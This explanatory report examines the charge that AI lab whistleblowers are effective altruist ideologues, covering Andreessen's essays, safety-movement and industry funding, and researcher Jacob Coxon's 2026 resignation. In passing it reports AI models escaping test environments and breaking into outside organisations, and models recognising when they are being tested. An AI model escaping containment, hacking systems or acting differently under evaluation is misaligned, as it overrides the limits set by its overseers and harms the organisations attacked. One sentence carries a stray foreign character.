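# The charge that AI lab whistleblowers are effective altruist ideologues

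## What is the charge, and who makes it?

Since the early 2020s, a number of employees have left the leading AI companies and then warned the public that those companies take too little care over safety. A common reply is about the person rather than the warning. Investors, accelerationists and political commentators say that the former employee belongs to effective altruism, a movement with its own beliefs about AI and its own rich donors, and is repeating what the movement already thought. In September 2026 they said this about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, with a post on X that drew 159 million views, as Newton reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

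Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members work on malaria or farm animal welfare. Others treat AI catastrophe as a top priority because they think a disaster that cut off humanity's long future would matter more than almost anything else. The largest funder of EA and of AI safety groups is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

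"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A doomer need not have any connection to EA. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and its name parodies EA. A former Google engineer who posts as "Based Beff Jezos" claims to have founded it, according to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, and its followers call it a "meta-religion". Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It invests heavily in AI and spends heavily on AI policy, including through a $100 million political action committee it helped launch (Johnston 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*).

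This report follows the press in using "whistleblower" for any current or former employee who publicly criticises an AI company's safety conduct. American statutes are narrower, protecting particular disclosures to particular recipients. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, covers certain safety staff who take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior in the company. Resigning and posting a warning online is not whistleblowing in this legal sense. The difference bears on the charge because a regulator can check a document whoever supplied it, while public warnings can be harder to check. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon in its headline, and the quoted statement is largely a judgement. Listeners who cannot check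 a judgement tend to rely on what they know about the person making it.

### Andreessen's two essays

The fullest early statement of the argument is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a nearly 7,000-word essay published in June 2023. Andreessen told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had arrived in Washington, a remark reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). The essay applies a pattern from the economics of regulation to the people calling for AI rules. In the Prohibition era, Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they sincerely thought it was destroying society, and bootleggers supported the ban because they sold illegal alcohol. Andreessen considers the Baptists of AI to be the people who believe it threatens human existence ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and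 the bootleggers to be chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation protects them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform of 2010, which reformers wanted as a way to break up the big banks. He says the big banks captured the reform and then grew larger.

The argument so far does not require anyone to be lying. A Baptist can be honest, and by Andreessen's account even right, and still end up providing cover for a cartel. This is a serious argument about regulation, and a reader who is very worried about AI could accept all of it.

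The two categories then start to overlap. Andreessen writes that a cynic would count critics as bootleggers if they are paid by universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets. A few pages later he makes the claim in his own voice, writing that there is a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers", and that readers should process their statements "appropriately". Almost anyone who studies AI risk for a living fails this test, as does any professional AI investor. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, pointed out sarcastically that Andreessen's reassurances also boost the value of AI companies. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links behind the claim about paid critics. It led to a project by researchers already employed by Stanford, who had reported many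 benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen does concede that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he turns to the merits. He argues that the fear of extinction rests on a category error. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and because evolution did not shape it to fight for survival, it has no goals and will not come to want anything. He also calls the doomers' position unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are arguments, so Jacobs was too harsh in complaining that the essay offers only name-calling at this point, but they are short, and the second was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Newton notes that Anthropic's models have since broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three outside organisations,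 which counts against the assurance that people control whatever code they own, though it does not show that extinction is coming.

Andreessen calls the Baptists' position extreme and then questions their motives too, which he says he normally would not do. He offers three explanations: some of the people who build AI confess guilt to claim credit for important work, some safety experts are in it for the salary, and "AI risk" has become a millenarian cult, with a coming transformation, a devout few and a purified world afterwards. He says the cult has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including, "until recently", Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the collapsed crypto exchange FTX and was once a leading EA funder. He does not name effective altruism in the passage. He also uses "doomer" very broadly, to include people worried about hate speech or jobs. *'Don't let the thought police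 suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023), a report on the essay, is mostly about speech control and hardly mentions extinction.

The second text, published that October, is more of a creed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declares a belief in accelerationism, calls the deaths that slower AI would fail to prevent "a form of murder", and puts Based Beff Jezos at the top of a list of patron saints. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under many names, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this a literal enemies list. Andreessen's statement that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas" sounds milder than the June essay, but he adds that these ideas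 have "captured" people, whose resentment gives them mistaken values, and that techno-optimists must help them escape it. A reader who accepts this has little reason to listen to what those people report.

Both texts attack a field and predate the 2024 departures from OpenAI that made lab whistleblowers a familiar type. The June essay refers to a departing insider only once, when its passage about true believers links to a *New York Times* report from the previous month on Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, quitting Google. Andreessen thus places Hinton among the "Baptists", his term for the sincere believers.

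### From the field to the insiders

Critics began making the charge against people inside the companies a month after the manifesto. On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days. Commentators quickly found that two of the four had links to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of an EA umbrella charity in Britain. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had backed OpenAI early, wrote in *The Information* that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. OpenAI had told the news site VentureBeat that same month that none of its directors were effective altruists.

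The affiliations were real, but nobody produced evidence that they explained the vote. The vote also needed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, neither known as an effective altruist. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and said that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors were not whistleblowers either, but the episode gave people a ready way to explain safety disputes inside a lab by looking up where those involved had worked and inquiring no further.

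In April 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak, and mentioned that Aschenbrenner had ties to effective altruism. He had worked for the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking operation. The reporter was adding background rather than making an accusation, but the article shows how early the label was applied to people who left under suspicion. Aschenbrenner said that the "leak" was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. The label was a poor guide to his opinions. Within two months he had published a long essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence ahead of China, and he went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI.

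By September 2026 the charge had become much more elaborate. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw Coxon's post as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. It also quotes Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company and replied to Thayer that the groundwork for a "psy op" had been laid long before. Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher who wants to build human-level AI and thinks the doomers are wrong about it, made a more careful case in a long post, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). On the other side, Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on former employees for reasons of their own. Johnston, who works for a watchdog group hostile to the big AI firms, accepts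 that well-funded organisations are trying to put AI risk in front of the public and that they deserve scepticism too.

### The industry's critics make it too

Some of the sharpest attacks on EA come from people who don't want AI to go faster. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that it drives the race to build general AI and draws attention away from the people current systems harm. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that superintelligence and space colonisation are fantasies that flatter the billionaires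 who fund them. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who has long held that the industry's finances are unsound, treats talk of all-powerful AI as advertising. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, worries about the fortunes that effective altruists on Anthropic's staff have made from its stock market listing.

These writers agree with Andreessen that a strange belief system lies behind the warnings, but with almost nothing else he says. He thinks the believers will stifle a wonderful technology, while Gebru and Torres think the believers are building a harmful one and are closely related to the accelerationists. The Economist likewise wrote of "warring cults". Andreessen wants fewer rules, whereas Gebru wants companies held to account for what they already sell. Gebru's own history is a counterexample to the idea that only effective altruists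 leave AI companies with a warning.

### Four accusations in one

People who call a whistleblower "just an EA" may mean that the whistleblower is insincere, is sincere but sees everything through an earlier belief, is taking part in a coordinated campaign, or has undisclosed funding. Andreessen's June essay alone makes versions of the first two charges and says a good deal about money. Each charge needs its own evidence, but people often present proof of one as proof of another.

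To show insincerity, a critic would need private messages that contradict the public warning, or conduct that makes no sense if the speaker believes the warning, such as buying shares in the company while predicting that it will end the world. Critics more often point to a motive. They say AI companies gain when talk of dangerous power excites investors and brings in rules that only incumbents can afford. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that this makes the companies flawed messengers. But the company's motive does not explain well why an employee would quit and tell the public that the company is reckless. A long record is good evidence of sincerity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in a 2022 talk that a powerful AI that thought it could kill us probably would. Claude did not exist then, and there was much less money in saying so.

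The claim that the belief came before the job is easier to support, and Goertzel cares about it most. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but says Coxon held it before working on a frontier model. He also points out that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, has for years advised people who want to make a difference to take jobs at the big labs and change them from within. Dated affiliations can show that someone held the belief before joining, but not that the job taught them nothing. A critic who wanted to show that would need evidence that the speaker made the same claims before joining, that the warning contains nothing specific to the company, and preferably that colleagues without the belief saw the same things and were untroubled. At Anthropic, the prior belief barely distinguishes one employee from another, because the founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid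 too little attention to safety, and the sense of doom has helped the company recruit ever since.

Coordination means that people planned something together. Drafts shared before publication, messages agreeing on a date, or a contract with a publicist would establish it. Thayer's evidence was that accounts belonging to known doomers amplified Coxon's post in its first minutes, that the amplifiers share funders, and that a bill to ban superintelligence had appeared at about the same time. People who follow a subject closely will pass on a post like that within minutes even if nobody asks them to, so the speed is only weak evidence of planning.

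The charge of undisclosed funding is the easiest of the four to check, but it combines two claims, that the speaker received money and that the speaker hid it. Tax filings and grant databases can show a payment's size and date. Whether the speaker hid it depends on what they said and on whether anyone would reasonably have expected them to mention it. A scholarship from years before the job is weak evidence that the speaker was paid to say something. A current salary from an advocacy group, or a grant with conditions about what to say, would be much stronger evidence. A funding network that includes both the speaker and the speaker's allies shows only that the same few donors fund much of the field, which nobody in the field disputes.

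## What did Politico report about Open Philanthropy, and who funds the other side?

The best-known account of what those donors do in Washington is a series in Politico. The first article, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had, in Bordelon's words, "effectively created" the year before.

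### The Horizon fellows

A Horizon fellow is a specialist, usually in AI or biotechnology, who works in a government office at no cost to that office. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. If a host accepts them, Horizon pays them to work there full time for a year or two, most at a base salary of $105,000.

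Bordelon found fellows in the offices of senators working on AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The senators' offices played down the fellows' role. Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said senior aides supervised theirs.

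Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried that the talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to help the largest firms, because only a few companies could meet the requirements.

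Raji's argument, like Andreessen's about Baptists and bootleggers, doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules aimed only at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Raji and Levine each have a point, because a licence required only above some level of capability leaves a small firm alone until it nears that level, then protects the firms that already have one. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

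On the fellows, Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". That is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's call for the first cohort, which invited people to apply to Open Philanthropy, promised that "we will facilitate introductions to the relevant hiring managers", and made any renewal depend on the foundation's agreement. Zwetsloot's account could reconcile the two. He said that he had no legal entity at first, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it independently. If so, the "we" was largely Zwetsloot's team writing under Open Philanthropy's name, though no applicant could have known that. Bordelon also found a 2022 document saying that the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but did not expect any particular worldview.

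The first cohort had 15 fellows and cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. The page lists ten fellows at think tanks and research centres, three in federal agencies and two in Congress. Bordelon found many of the placements listed on Horizon's own website, so Lazzaro (2023) overstated the secrecy in writing days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

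The critics have a better case on donor disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought that using an intermediary hid where the fellows came from. Zwetsloot would not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, and the answer has since become harder to find. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon's largest gifts in 2024 included $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for donors who need not be named. Horizon has meanwhile grown. It reports in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is adding 35 in 2026.

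### RAND, the lobbyists and the companies' own fellows

Levine and Zwetsloot had both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, put technical fellows in Congress. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for that association's new AI fellows in the Senate. Stretton's objection applies at least as well to these companies, since they had a direct commercial stake in the bills.

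Another Politico article that month concerned RAND, a large think tank, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz recounted its findings in a hostile letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. RAND's spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. A third grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, added $10.5 million that October. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all three grants at his discretion. He was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

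This is the most substantial finding in the series, because it connects one donor's grantee to the text of a government order. RAND answered that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its analysis. The timing does not refute that, and people who had worried about AI for years would probably have written similar drafts with another funder's money. But the money helped put them in a position to write these drafts. Cruz overstated the connection when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since no AI company owns or runs it.

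Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (February 2024) reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists, and that each had spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Critics called the effort a smokescreen against regulation and competition. The sums were small by Washington standards. Lazzaro put the federal lobbying of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter, though that covers every subject and not just AI. The comparison also understates the safety side's funding, because most of it went to research and fellowships, which do not count as lobbying. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) alone received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

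The Center for AI Policy, in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, accepted that industry should have a say but accused the big companies of trying to block every mandatory safeguard. Politico's coverage soon shifted. Its 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, that had persuaded some lawmakers to soften their language. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, was now unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on them.

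### From policy staff to whistleblowers

Bordelon's October article documents who paid policy staff. It does not report that Open Philanthropy paid or directed anyone who later left an AI company with a warning. The only recent lab employee among its fellows is the one in Blumenthal's office, and Stretton's complaint about such people was that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Critics in 2023 said that effective altruist money served OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the charge against whistleblowers is that it attacks them. A big enough network could do both, but evidence that it served the companies is not evidence that it attacks them.

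To argue from a Senate fellow's salary that money shaped an engineer's resignation letter, a critic would have to show that the engineer took money from the network and that the payment, or the hope of another, depended on what the engineer said in public. A grant alone would not show that the payment depended on the engineer's statements, since foundations mostly fund people who already agree with them.

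Later reports have added details about the network but not these links. The Washington Examiner's 2025 report *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also found that two fellows had worked on export controls for AI chips, which many effective altruists support. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI, which is surprising if the aim was to install believers.

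The newspaper covered earlier events in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on chip exports. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The newspaper acknowledges that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

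The most sweeping attempt is *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. It describes effective altruist donors and "the people behind Anthropic" as a single political machine. The headline figure combines $5.9 billion that donors have already given with $37.8 billion, about 86 per cent of the total, that they have only promised. Much of the promised money would come from Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

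Bull Moose may still have guessed too low about the amount. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at Anthropic's listing price. But the article is about charities in fields such as global health and animal welfare that hope for a share, and nobody can yet say how much will go to politics. Bull Moose's summary discusses think tanks, Senate fellowships and donations to Democrats, but gives no example of a payment to an employee who quit an AI company.

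### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Two of the largest funders of AI safety work also invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-person board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

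A suspicious reader could conclude that the funders are paying for alarm about AI while owning part of Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab. Their shares would gain value from rules that hurt its rivals more, or from coverage that treats it as the responsible lab. Another interpretation is that they先 feared AI first and bought a say in a company that might build it more safely. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that he moved the stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. By the time Anthropic went public, the stake was worth billions. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that described Moskovitz as worried that Anthropic was moving too fast for society to control.

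The transfer removes most of the case for personal greed, but an institutional interest remains, because the charity's future budget now depends partly on Anthropic's share price. Open Philanthropy's new name does not change this interest, as Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its mission was the same and that it wanted to help more donors give well. But a financial interest in Anthropic is a reason to go easy on the company, and a former employee who publicly calls it reckless is, if anything, costing these donors money. A financial motive would better explain a campaign against OpenAI.

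### The money against regulation

Companies that want lighter rules have more money and a larger presence in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders. Not all of that money came from opponents of regulation, since the total includes spending by Anthropic, which has supported certain regulations. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Most of them represented corporate interests.

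Industry groups court congressional staff too. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a technology nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) described similar tours of San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, paid for by a group full of lobbyists for OpenAI, a16z and others. Horizon fellowships probably give their funders more influence per person than these trips do, because a fellowship lasts a year or more and a trip only a few days.

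Leading the Future, the political action committee that a16z helped launch, is a super PAC, so it can spend without limit on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The other main donors at its start in August 2025 were the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Much of the money the three promised was never spent on campaigning. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in mid-October that it had spent $28.4 million and that it and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left. It had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and Conway reportedly regretted giving at all. It spent the most, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner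 later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Safety groups spent heavily in the same elections. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance took in $1.65 million in new donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 53. Some of the safety groups' money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hashim, who once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, concluded that the safety coalition was willing to outspend its opponents. The amounts he lists are well short of Leading the Future's total, but they cover only some of the safety groups' spending. People and companies in the AI industry now fund both sides, including OpenAI's president on Leading the Future's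 side and Anthropic on the safety groups' side.

Spending on social media is harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". Model Republic has a side in this dispute because it belongs to the Midas Project, the watchdog group where Johnston works, but its method is easy to follow. The influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address before reaching the article, and many of the final addresses carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Under an archived copy of its terms, the firm pays creators for clicks and similar actions. Model Republic found at least two dozen AI campaigns that fit this pattern, and most of the posts were not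 labeled as advertisements.

There is good evidence that someone paid for the posts, but much weaker evidence of who it was. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group that does not reveal its donors and has ties to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a similar group with links to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. But Urban Legend has many clients with conflicting aims, and several campaigns called OpenAI "woke", which Brockman is unlikely to have wanted. Urban Legend declined to comment. If shared acquaintances are not enough to trace a whistleblower's opinions to a donor, ties like these are not enough to conclude that Andreessen paid for the posts about doomers.

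## How well did the charge fit Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026?

Critics looked into Jacob Coxon's past within days of his resignation and found apparent links to effective altruism. This makes his case a fairer test of the charge than most.

Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, not to check whether they were safe. He had spent about three years at the two leading labs, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling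 with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he said he was leaving the industry.

By Johnston's count, the posts passed 100 million views overnight and had 173 million by 25 September. X counts views rather than people, so the audience was smaller, but it was still very large for a message that the newsletter Obsolete said was not news to AI insiders. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI rose more among the public's concerns in one week than in the whole previous year.

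Outsiders can check some of what Coxon asserted. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, which those developers can confirm or deny. He later told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which outside evaluators can look for too. His statement that neither company is acting responsibly is a judgement that depends on how much risk a company may fairly take while its rivals press on. His other claims are forecasts that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

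Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that people at the labs sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. Someone trying to smear Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer that he had not seen it compromise safety. But it also means that his warning rests mostly on his judgement, and a speaker's background matters most when the claim is a judgement.

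Fortune wrote in its headline that Coxon had quit in alarm "at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had worked at Anthropic for four months.

### The scholarship and the fellowship

The money allegation comes from the Capital Research Center, the conservative watchdog group where Parker Thayer works. It reported, based on its reading of foundation filings, that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given Coxon $20,159 in 2022 under a "long-term future scholarship" programme. Goertzel repeats the claim but warns that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He writes that the programme certainly existed and had a budget of several million dollars. The award probably happened, since a sum as odd as $20,159 looks copied from a document, but a copy of the filing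 would settle the question.

The scholarship is poor evidence that someone paid for the warning. Nothing in the published allegation suggests that the scholarship came with conditions on what Coxon could say four years later, and its value, $20,159, is small compared with an OpenAI researcher's pay.

Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so his finances are a little more complicated than he made them sound. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That answers the suspicion that his warnings were advertising for Anthropic. But he still stands to gain if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, and to lose if it leads to rules that slow OpenAI down.

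Goertzel briefly makes a better financial point. Coxon told *Time* that he admired the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and hoped to do work "in that vein", explaining to the public what the next few years may bring. Such jobs often depend on the donors who fund AI safety, so Coxon may have a career interest in being a well-known critic, though he has stated his plans openly and anyone can take them into account.

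The scholarship is much better evidence of prior belief, because people do not usually apply for money to improve the long-term future unless they already care about it. Goertzel adds that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken grants from two effective altruist funds. The fellowship is weaker evidence, since we can infer little about a fellow's views from the college's donors. Together, though, the two make it likely that Coxon was at least partly involved in the movement before he worked on a frontier model.

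Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry to change it from inside and then chose his moment. He says there is nothing wrong with seeing the labs that way, but "it's just not how he presented himself". This criticism is only partly fair. In the passages the Associated Press quoted, Coxon describes what AI researchers believe and what their employers are doing, but does not say that the job converted him. Much of the conversion story, in which a programmer reconsiders his work one day and quits, came from news coverage.

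Someone already afraid of AI can also join a lab hoping that careful people inside can steer it, and then find that they can't. Coxon told Mills that his breaking point was competitive pressure combined with models that were getting harder to monitor. That is compatible with having worried for years. Still, knowing about the scholarship would have helped readers, and Coxon could easily have mentioned it in one sentence.

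### Was it a campaign?

Thayer's other argument is that people at groups with effective altruist funding spread Coxon's post quickly, but this is only weak evidence of planning. Elon Musk's reply about a "psy op" contained no evidence. Oddly, Musk apparently objected to the people raising the concern while sharing much of it himself. Johnston lists him, with Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the lab leaders who have endorsed finding ways to pace frontier development.

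By late October the accusation had widened beyond Coxon's resignation. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, treats the resignation as one of three events that effective altruists exploited to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Another was OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American labs signed a week later.

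Wang has real evidence linking the letter to effective altruism. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. The case against Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker and consists only of a past job at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic backs.

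This evidence shows that people with ties to effective altruism helped organise a letter in July, but not that they organised Coxon's resignation in September. The timing also has a simpler explanation. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alarmed many people at once, and donors did not cause it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI "kill switch" bill two days after the disclosure and cited the incident as his reason. Wang points out that Anthropic is among the largest contributors to Lieu's campaign. Coxon likewise cited the summer's security incidents, telling Mills that they had made the danger evident. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the day after the resignation that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had probably been working on it for more than a day, but he could have done that without advance word from Coxon.

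The most damaging allegation came on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a technology publication, posted on X that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. A forum user copied the post to the conservative message board Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*). The post attributes the story to unnamed "familiar sources". One of them, described as having direct knowledge, said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of halting advanced AI, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

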